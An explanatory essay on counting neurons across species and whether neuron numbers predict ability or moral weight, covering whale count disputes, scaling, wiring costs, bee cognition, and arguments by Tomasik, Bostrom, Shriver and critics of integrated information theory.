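Biologists count neurons in two main ways. With the isotropic fractionator, they dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and count them in small samples. A stain for a protein called NeuN shows which nuclei came from neurons. With stereology, they count cells in small parts of thin slices and scale the result up to the whole region.

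The table separates the cerebral cortex from the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Birds lack mammals' layered cortex, so their entry refers to the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain.

| Animal | Method | Whole brain | Cortex or pallium | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee worker | Older cell count | 810,000 | None | None |
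| Raven | Fractionator | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Under 1 billion |
| Human | Fractionator, four men | 86 billion | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| African elephant | Fractionator, one animal | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |
| Northern minke whale | Fractionator, one animal | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | Stereology, ten animals | Not counted | 37 billion | Not counted |

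The honeybee figure comes from *Arthropod spatial cognition*, and the raven figures come from a survey of bird brains by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that the elephant has three times as many neurons as a human but only a third as many in the cortex. They conclude that superior human ability goes with the number of cortical neurons rather than the total. In their introduction, however, they propose that the best guide to ability is the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and the elephant is far ahead on that measure. They also note that the cerebellum contributes to thinking, so there is no obvious reason to leave it out.

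The popular figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it is the average of four male brains, which is compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains averaged 67 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex alone, with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

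Whales are the most disputed case. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that a pilot whale has almost twice as many cortical neurons as a human. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) argues that such estimates are far too high. It reports 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier stereological count for the species, and predicts only about 3 billion in a pilot whale.

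Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue, since they counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But a small random sample doesn't make estimates too high on average, and the random error from counting 200 neurons is only about 7%, while the two minke estimates differ by a factor of four. Sampling the wrong places does not seem to explain the gap either, because the densest piece of grey matter in the new study had 4,510 neurons per milligram, while the older count implies an average of about 11,000.

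The new method could also be wrong if the stain failed to mark some neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues take the two studies' fairly close counts of other cells as a sign that their method works. But if 9.6 billion neurons had been counted among the 133 billion other cells, they would have increased that number by only about 7%, too little to notice. The lower count still seems more likely, because it fits the pattern across dozens of other mammals and the two methods have agreed in direct comparisons on other brains. Using both methods on the same whale would be a better test.

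### Why volume misleads

In most groups of mammals, species with larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons. Across the non-primate species that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues compared, the mass of the cortex grows as the number of its neurons to the power 1.58, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons weighs about 38 times as much. In primates the power is 1.09, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons weighs only about 12 times as much. A primate cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would have about 36 billion neurons, compared with the whale's 3.2 billion.

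Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that the grey matter of the cortex, which contains most of its neurons and synapses, has about 3,700 neurons per milligram in elephants, 21,000 in humans and up to 122,000 in mice. Neurons are much more densely packed in humans than in other mammals with brains as large, though the human density is not unusual for mammals in general.

*Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compared 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, and found that a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird, has twice as many neurons as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile.

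Birds also distribute their neurons differently from mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium per cerebellar neuron and songbirds have about one, while mammals have 0.26 cortical neurons per cerebellar neuron. Two brains with the same total number of neurons can therefore have very different numbers available for a particular kind of work.

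Even within a species, the relative volume of a brain region can be a poor guide to how many cells it has. *Sex- and Male-Morph-Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (Barrett and Godfrey, 2026) reports on a desert bee with two types of male. Small males find mates by sight, and their visual regions are larger relative to the rest of the brain than those of large males. But these regions have fewer cells, and the cells are less densely packed.

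### Distance, delay and wiring

The commenter who said that a larger brain's connections may be less efficient did not explain why, but neuroscientists have found several possible reasons. Jon Kaas discussed them in a 2000 paper on the design problems of larger and smaller cortexes, and Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin explain how wiring's need for space and energy shapes brains in *Principles of Neural Design* (2015).

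A neuron that connects to 10,000 others directly reaches 1% of a brain with a million neurons, but only 0.0001% of one with 10 billion. It would need 100 million connections to reach 1% of the larger brain. A signal between two arbitrary neurons in the larger brain therefore usually has to pass through more cells, and the theorems about sparse networks predict a slowdown in that situation.

The distances are longer too. Suppose an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, conducts at 10 metres per second. A signal then takes 1 millisecond to travel 1 centimetre and 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. If a task needs ten such signals in a row, and each receiving neuron takes 5 milliseconds to respond, the small brain finishes in

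$$10 \times (5 + 1) = 60 \text{ milliseconds},$$

while the large one takes $10 \times (5 + 10) = 150$ milliseconds. The same circuit takes two and a half times as long just because its neurons are further apart.

Thicker axons conduct faster but take up much more space. In axons insulated with myelin, speed grows roughly in proportion to diameter. An axon that carries a signal 10 centimetres in 1 millisecond would therefore have to be about ten times as thick, as well as ten times as long, as one that carries it 1 centimetre in the same time. It would take up about 1,000 times the volume.

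This is also why white matter, with its long axons, grows faster than grey matter. If the number of neurons doubles while their density stays the same, the grey matter doubles in volume, and distances within it grow by a factor of about 1.26, the cube root of two. If the number of long axons also doubles and each grows longer by the same factor of 1.26, the white matter grows by a factor of about 2.5. If the axons also become thick enough to keep delays constant, it grows by a factor of four. White matter is only a small part of the cortex in shrews, but in the elephant it weighs 1,382 grams, nearly as much as the grey matter at 1,431 grams.

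Larger brains can limit these costs by keeping most connections short. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* explains that growth pushes neurons in different regions apart, and that larger brains may become more modular as a result. In a modular brain, groups of neighbouring neurons do much of their processing locally and send fewer long-distance signals.

Modularity also makes the delay calculation less of a problem for the simulation argument. If a small brain's circuit fits into one module of a large brain, signals between its neurons need not cross the whole brain. The circuit would still take up more space than the original if the large brain's neurons were less densely packed. In elephant grey matter, a circuit from a mouse's cortex would take up about 33 times as much space, so its neurons would be about three times as far apart. The difference would be smaller in a primate or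 a songbird.

The objection has a sound physical basis, but its strength depends on how a brain grows. These physical constraints reduce what a larger brain gains from each added neuron if its work requires constant exchange between distant regions, but they do not show that adding neurons makes the whole brain less capable.

### What a very small brain can do

*Are bigger brains better?* (Chittka and Niven, 2009) argues that insects are capable of much more than their brain size suggests, which suggests that ability does not depend mainly on the number of neurons. Honeybees can count and sort objects into categories (Queen Mary University of London, *Professor Lars Chittka talks about insects, consciousness and an ability to count*). The smallest insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, but still fly, mate and search for hosts. In one species of wasp, only 215 of the brain's neurons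 have a nucleus, so a method that counts nuclei would miss the rest.

Chittka and Niven point to neural network models in which counting, attention and categorisation need very few neurons. A toy network makes this plausible for counting. One ReLU unit receives an input of 1 whenever the animal passes a landmark, and keeps a running total through a connection of strength 1 to itself. A second unit subtracts 2 from this total, so it stays at zero until the third landmark. These two units are enough to find food at the third landmark on a route.

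A simple form of attention needs just as few neurons. The two units described earlier, which each subtract the other's input, detect when exactly one input is 1. If the inputs are instead signals of different strengths, only the unit for the stronger signal becomes active. Recognising the landmark may take many more neurons, since more than half of a honeybee's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process what it sees.

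According to Chittka and Niven, large brains exist because large animals need larger neurons, for basic physical reasons, and because larger brains repeat the same circuits many times. Repetition makes perception more precise. If 100 neurons measure the same thing with independent random errors, their average has a tenth of the typical error of one neuron. More circuits also allow finer detail, more parallel processing and more storage. Chittka told Live Science in *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* that repetition can add detail to remembered images or sounds without making the processing more complex. He and Niven doubt that these advantages produce new kinds of behaviour, and suggest that modularity and the connections between modules may matter more.

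This is a good argument against judging an animal's abilities by brain size alone, but a weaker argument that extra neurons add little. Counting three landmarks does not require the same network as adding two long numbers, even if people call both numerical abilities. There is also no sharp line between more storage and a new ability. Vocabularies of 20 and 20,000 words differ only in quantity, but a person needs something closer to 20,000 to explain how a car engine works.

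Brain size also seems to matter among honeybees. In *Brain Composition and Olfactory Learning in Honey Bees*, Gronenberg and Couvillon tested how well individual bees learned about smells and then examined their brains. Bees with larger brains tended to learn better. The mushroom body, which is involved in learning and memory, was the only brain part that correlated positively with performance.

### Does the number of neurons predict ability?

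Species with larger brains tend to perform better on some tests. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reports that self-control and a combined score of several mental abilities are strongly related to absolute brain size. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey by Sol and colleagues in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to find new ways of feeding. This is better evidence than most because it concerns problems that birds solve in the wild.

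The number of neurons may also explain some surprising results in birds. One test of self-control puts food inside a transparent cylinder, so the animal must go to an open end instead of reaching straight for the food. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ravens succeeded every time, as did chimpanzees, whose brains are about 26 times as large. Jackdaws, with brains 70 to 94 times smaller than those of bonobos and gorillas, did better than both. Because these birds' brains are densely packed with neurons, the results are less surprising than the difference in size suggests, although a chimpanzee still has several times as many cortical neurons as a raven has neurons in its pallium.

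Parrots are a problem for this explanation. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that parrots passed only 45% of cylinder trials, while crows and their relatives passed 96%, although the two groups have similar brain sizes and neuron densities. Parrots often do as well as crows on other demanding tests. The difference could therefore come from a particular circuit, how parrots approach objects, or a poor test.

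Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that although neuron numbers are related to ability, the relationship is too noisy to predict what a species can do. One reason is body size, which explains about 80% of the variation in neuron numbers in the forebrain across mammals and about 90% across primates. If primates with more neurons do better on a test, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the neurons or something else that comes with a larger body, such as a longer life in which to learn.

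*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* finds that absolute brain size predicts primates' test scores better than brain size relative to body size does, but that body size predicts them better still. It also describes the data on primates' abilities as neither accurate nor comprehensive. A large body is unlikely to make a monkey good at puzzles, so a strong correlation in such data is not enough to identify a cause.

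Related species also tend to resemble each other, which makes a sample look larger than it is. If ten species of crow do well on a test and ten species of pigeon do badly, the data may reflect a single difference between their ancestors rather than 20 independent cases. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that allowed for this and used actual neuron counts, Sol and colleagues' survey of feeding. In that survey, both absolute and relative measures of the brain were related to innovation.

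Comparisons within species avoid many of these problems, but their results are mixed. Caspar and colleagues point out that the bred guppies support an effect of neuron number, but researchers failed to find one in laboratory mice. They also withdrew an earlier argument that cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater ability, because the new minke count makes that comparison doubtful.

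Differences in wiring also add noise to the relationship between brain size and ability. According to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, the pattern of connections between neurons is as important as their number, and possibly more so. Crows provide indirect support for this. The *NSF Workshop Report* notes that their forebrains are organised quite differently from those of mammals, but that some of the circuits have similar features. A count of neurons would not show these differences or similarities.

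### Brain volume and test scores in humans

One of the correlations in Scott Alexander's post, between brain size and IQ in people, is real but weak. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig, Lars Penke and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. The square of this correlation, about 6%, is the share of the variation in scores associated with differences in volume.

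If brain volume and scores both follow a bell curve, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average scores about 3.6 IQ points above average, and in 42% of randomly chosen pairs, the person with the smaller brain gets the higher score. The correlation therefore supports a modest tendency for people with larger brains to score higher. To the extent that the tests measure intelligence, it also contradicts the claim that a larger brain must be at least as smart as a smaller one.

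The correlation also does not show that brain volume causes the difference in scores, since childhood nutrition or illness could affect both. Pietschnig and colleagues also found signs that researchers had often left small, non-significant correlations out of their reports. Brain volume is also not a measure of how many neurons a person has. In the data on five women that Goriely discusses, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while one weighing 1,386 grams had 62 billion. Five brains are too few to rule out a relationship between size and neuron count, but they show that a person with a smaller brain can have more neurons.

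### What a lower score means

An animal can fail a test even if it has the ability that researchers want to measure. It may be uninterested in the reward, afraid of the equipment, unable to see the difference between two cards or badly suited to moving a lever. Even male and female guppies needed different rewards. Senses, habits and experience differ much more between species, so a test that suits one may not suit another.

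Jackdaws beat gorillas on the cylinder task despite having much smaller brains. Gorillas may still have a circuit for holding back an impulse but not use it when food is in plain sight, much as larger language models failed the original Modus Tollens question but solved it after seeing a worked example. To show that the function is missing, researchers would have to vary the reward, the equipment and the training and find that the gorillas still failed.

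A species may consistently fail at a task because of its sense organs rather than its brain. Honeybees can work out where the sun is from the polarisation of light in a patch of blue sky. People have about 100,000 times as many neurons but generally cannot do this, because their eyes are almost insensitive to polarisation. With a polarising filter, a person can learn to find the sun the same way.

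## What the argument supports about moral weight

Versions of the argument also appear in ethics, where the conclusion is about moral weight, or how much a being's welfare counts compared with another's. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik credits one version to Robert Wiblin. It compares a mouse with Mouse+, an imaginary animal with the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and much more, so perhaps its extra features should count for something. Tomasik calls this a dominance argument, after the game theory term for a strategy that is never worse than another and sometimes better.

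### From Mouse+ to a human

Mouse+ contains the mouse's brain by stipulation, so the possibility claim and the actuality claim are both true of it, whereas for real brains the first can be true when the second is false. The conclusion still depends on an assumption about the extra machinery. If that machinery included a circuit that dampens pain, Mouse+ might be able to do everything the mouse does but suffer less from the same injury.

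Applying the argument to a human and a mouse requires the further premise that the human brain contains the processes that make the mouse's welfare matter. Tomasik notes that humans and rodents both have "hedonic hotspots", with a volume of about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents. Having the same kind of region makes the premise plausible, but does not prove that the human one includes the mouse's circuit. The premise is much less secure for a human and an insect, whose brains are organised very differently.

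"Counting for more" can also mean two things, a distinction Tomasik takes from the philosopher David DeGrazia. If a blow causes 10 units of suffering in a human and 5 in a raccoon, hitting the human is worse even if every unit counts the same. The second meaning is that each unit counts for more in a human. Mouse+ supports at most the first, because the extra machinery gives no reason to value the same amount of suffering differently.

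### Insects inside a human brain

Tomasik is undecided about brain size, but he gives two objections to weighting animals in proportion to it. The first is that large brains are not many copies of small ones. Suppose a rat's brain has subroutines equivalent to 1,000 insect brains. When the rat is hurt, its high-level systems respond with suffering, but many of the subroutines may keep passing along information as before, whereas an insect's whole brain would respond to an injury.

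The second objection is that small brains may matter more per neuron. A larger share of a bee's neurons than of a human's may be involved in pain, and evolution has forced the bee's brain to use its neurons efficiently. He suggests weighting animals by $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A human has about $10^5$ times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much, which gives $\alpha = 2/5$. A human has a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse, and would then count about 16 times as much. He derived the exponent from his intuition about cockroaches, so it isn't evidence for that intuition.

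Tomasik also doubts that the absolute number of pain signals is the right measure. Fifty might be barely noticeable to a human whose brain is also producing 500 pleasant signals, but overwhelming to a snail whose brain is producing only five pleasant ones. However, this reasoning gives absurd results when taken to an extreme. A branch predictor, a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which instructions come next, can only be right or wrong, so every wrong guess would be the worst thing that could happen to it. Hardly anyone would consider that as bad as a zebra being eaten alive.

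To show how the weight of an injury differs from that of a life, he pictures a human brain of 100 billion neurons as a million "insects" of 100,000 neurons each, with 100,000 of them suffering at any moment. A punch in the face raises that number to 200,000, so it adds only about 100,000 times as much suffering as an injury that makes one real insect suffer. Over ten minutes without a punch, the brain has 100,000 × 10 = 1 million "insect"-minutes of suffering, while a real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one minute. The human therefore suffers a million times as much as the insect over that period, in proportion to brain size.

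The two numbers apply to different questions. Preventing a punch only helps the parts that would have responded to it, whereas bringing an animal into existence adds everything all its parts go through. A single comparison cannot establish a power law such as Tomasik's conclusion that the effect of an injury grows as the number of "insects" to the power 5/6. If a punch always affected an extra tenth of the parts, a brain with 2 million parts would have 200,000 more suffering, exactly twice as many as a brain with 1 million, whereas the power law predicts about 178,000.

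He calls the example contrived and says he cares more about a real insect than about a part of a human brain with the same number of neurons. The example also assumes that the brain's parts can suffer separately, which is a much stronger claim than that the brain contains an insect's abilities.

### Duplicated brains

Exact copies are the simplest case for asking whether copying a function creates a second experience. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences, not one. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Nobody could ever cause new pain if the universe were also infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, because every possible human brain state would already exist somewhere.

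Bostrom then asks when the second experience begins. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and imagines splitting each of its wires lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle changes nothing. Inserting insulation along the line creates two computers, because the halves could now respond independently to different inputs. Moving them apart afterwards makes no difference.

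Doubling the parts is therefore not enough to create a second stream of experience. If someone duplicates every logic gate but joins the outputs again after each one, the two copies cannot act independently, and a single gate is too simple to have an experience. The two ways of doubling a network's width described earlier differ in the same way. Duplicated units feed into the same next layer, while two separate networks side by side can each respond to their own inputs. Both arrangements are equally wide, but on Bostrom's account only the separate networks could have two streams of experience.

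Bostrom's argument does not show that a circuit working as part of a larger brain has an experience of its own, because the circuit is not insulated from the rest of the brain. He also allows that a computer with unreliable components might have a fraction of an experience, say 0.85, which would feel the same as a whole one but be a smaller quantity of experience.

The same splitting can also support weighting by size. If inserting the insulation does not change the total amount of experience, each half has half of it, and the original brain had twice the moral weight of either. The disagreement is about whether separating the halves increases the total. In a later edit to *Sentience and brain size*, Tomasik (2009) says he might accept that dividing one mind into two doubles the moral weight.

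Surgeons have come close to performing this experiment on people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Joe Gottlieb puts the probability that such a patient has more than one subject of experience at 10% at most.

### Neuron counts as a proxy

People who compare charities or policies sometimes use neuron counts to convert one species' welfare into another's. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken 220 million, so a unit of human welfare would count about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. Adam Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* compares raising the welfare of ten humans by two units each with doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 20 units and the chickens 10,000/390, or about 25.6, so this method favours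 the chickens. Shriver's total for the chickens is half as large, so he concludes that the method favours the humans.

He finds few explicit arguments for converting neuron counts into moral weight. One is that more neurons bring more intelligence, which brings more moral weight. Both steps are doubtful. Neuron counts are a noisy guide to ability, and most people don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on a test. Intelligence can also make pain easier to bear, for example when someone knows that it will soon end. A separate report by Rethink Priorities finds that some aspects of cognitive sophistication seem to go with a wider range of intensity and others with a narrower one.

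Another argument is that every neuron adds to the amount of feeling. Shriver replies with a small network in which a chain of five neurons replaces one direct connection. Each neuron in the chain always makes the next one fire, so the output is the same, apart from any delay. The network has 62.5% more neurons, but it seems implausible that it has 62.5% more moral weight. The example undermines counting every neuron equally. It is a weaker objection to using neuron counts as a rough guide because, as Shriver acknowledges, brains tend to eliminate redundant neurons.

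Brain scans do not support a simple count either. Shriver describes a 2013 study by Wager and colleagues that used machine learning to detect physical pain from brain activity with over 90% accuracy. The pattern that indicated pain included reduced activity in some regions and increased activity in others. Within one person, more activity in certain regions tends to go with more pain, but researchers cannot use the amount of activity to compare pain between people.

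Extra neurons might let an animal distinguish more levels of pain. But if a pain scale from 0 to 10 gains half-points, the worst pain is still 10. The animal's capacity for suffering grows only if the scale also extends, say to 20, and Shriver knows of no particular reason to expect that it would.

A third argument is that feeling pain requires a minimum number of neurons, which is hard to deny. But a neuron count adds little where researchers can test directly for a relevant capacity, and bees show how much a small brain can do. In its summary of Shriver's work, Rethink Priorities recommends using neuron counts as one factor among many. Counts are at least available for far more species than behavioural tests are.

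### Conscious subsystems

A human could also count for more if the brain contains many minds besides the one that speaks. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules set out the argument in two premises. First, some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone. Second, anything that would be conscious alone is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

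A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block gives the second premise some support. In it, a billion people in China use radios to act as neurons and together reproduce the workings of one mind. If the whole system were conscious, the people in it would presumably remain conscious too. Block found it absurd that the system would have a mind, so he used the case to object to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does.

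Even a small probability of hidden minds can have a large effect on an expected value. If there is one for every 220 million neurons, a human brain has about 400 and a chicken's has one. With a probability of 0.2 for each premise, the expected number in a human is

$$0.04 \times 400 + 0.96 \times 1 \approx 17.$$

If there is one mind per 10,000 neurons, about the number in the smallest insect brains, the total could be 8.6 million minds. Even if that assumption and the two premises each have a probability of only 0.05, the expected number is 1,076.

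These sums depend on what they hold fixed. The first one fixes a chicken's value at 1. If we instead fix a human's value at 1, a chicken is worth 1/400 with probability 0.04 and 1 with probability 0.96, for an average of about 0.96. The human then counts only 1.04 times as much as the chicken, rather than 17 times, even though the probabilities are the same.

Fischer and his co-authors add that counting hidden minds would favour humans less than people might think. Chickens would have hidden minds too if such minds could be small enough, and theories that imply small parts of brains are conscious also make it more likely that mites and ants are conscious. Some estimates put campaigns for chicken welfare at 5,000 or more times as effective as the best health charities, if human and chicken welfare count equally. Even if the lowest estimate were ten times too high, the campaigns would still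 rank above the charities at a human-to-chicken ratio of 400.

Their strongest objection is to the first premise. A human has over 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but under functionalism a fly-sized group of 200,000 neurons would be conscious only if it had the right relations to senses, behaviour and other mental states. A fly's brain evolved to keep a fly alive, while each part of a human brain evolved to contribute to the rest. Fischer and colleagues consider it almost certain that no part of a human brain the size of a fly's performs identical functions. Similar functions might be enough for consciousness, but they know of no evidence that any part performs those either. The argument about intelligence has the same gap.

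### Same behaviour, different structure

Theories of consciousness differ on whether a large brain that reproduced everything a small one does would also reproduce the small brain's experience. Functionalists would generally say yes, if it reproduced the right internal functions. In structural theories, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect each other. In recurrent processing theory, for example, it requires signals that loop back. In integrated information theory (IIT), it depends on $\Phi$, a quantity calculated from how a system's parts constrain its past and future states.

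*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues that no experiment could support such theories. Any network with loops has a counterpart without them that gives the same outputs, at least approximately. The landmark counter described earlier keeps its total in a unit connected to itself. For a ten-step route, a row of ten units can replace this loop if each unit adds the current input to the total from the unit before it. In general, the version without loops works only for a limited time and often needs far more units.

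The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in the study of consciousness means people's reports or measures known to match them.
2. Every network with loops has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs, and vice versa.
3. Only measurements of their internal workings can tell the two apart.
4. Such measurements cannot serve as signs of consciousness from the start, because how the brain produces consciousness is the very thing in question.

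If structural theorists accept that the version without loops can be conscious, their theories are false. If they deny it, their theories are untestable, because both versions would describe their experiences in the same words. For example, a person whose sound-processing brain areas were replaced with a loop-free implant would still describe the sound of rain as they did before.

Defenders of IIT accept that the two networks would behave alike. *Consciousness* (2014) calls a loop-free system that behaved just like a human a "perfect" zombie, because its $\Phi$ would be zero. Defenders instead dispute the fourth premise. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think it is fair to judge whether another system is conscious using what we know about the inside of a human brain. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the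 unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) answers that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable, including people's reports of it. Because IIT takes its starting principles from those reports, the paper argues, accepting the theory would undermine the basis for it.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes practical, methodological and philosophical challenges to the argument. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend IIT's promise while conceding that $\Phi$ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has calculated it for one. They also cite as a success the finding, inspired by IIT, that the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in those in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. The finding also fits other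 theories, and Doerig and colleagues suggest that structure may merely accompany consciousness in humans because it makes brains efficient.

The unfolding argument is a good reason not to treat brain measurements as proof of a structural theory. But an untestable theory could still be true, so the argument does not settle what a mouse feels.

In Kim and Bassett's experiment, 1,000 host neurons simulated a 12-neuron guest network without containing it. If a guest network were complex enough to have experiences, a functionalist could attribute those experiences to the host as well, while IIT would require an analysis of the host's own structure.

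According to IIT, even an exact copy of a small brain inside a large one might have no experience of its own. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a region is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every region that overlaps it. If the whole brain has more than the copy, only the whole is conscious. This contradicts the second premise of the argument for conscious subsystems. The rule is an assumption, which Barrett and colleagues call reasonable but not obvious from introspection.

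### Possible and actual containment

Showing that a larger brain could contain a smaller one supports conclusions about what some brain of a given size could feel. Most conclusions about moral weight need further support because they concern the brains that animals actually have.

| Conclusion | Containment needed | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Some brain of human size could feel at least as much as a mouse | Possible | Reproducing the mouse's relevant processes reproduces its feelings |
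| A human feels at least as much as a mouse from the same injury | Actual | The injury activates these processes, and the rest of the brain does not weaken the feeling |
| A human brain has thousands of insect-like minds | Actual, thousands of times over | The parts remain conscious within a larger mind |

Tomasik uses an example to show why it is not enough that a creature could exist. Someone could in principle rearrange the matter of the universe into vast numbers of tiny creatures stubbing their toes, but that does not make the universe terrible as it is, since those creatures do not exist. Likewise, the fact that a human's neurons could form many insect brains gives no moral weight to insects that nobody has assembled.

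A human may still count for more than a mouse for reasons other than containment. For example, *experience size* argues that experiences can differ in size as well as intensity. If human experiences are larger, they could matter more even if no part of a human brain works like a mouse's.
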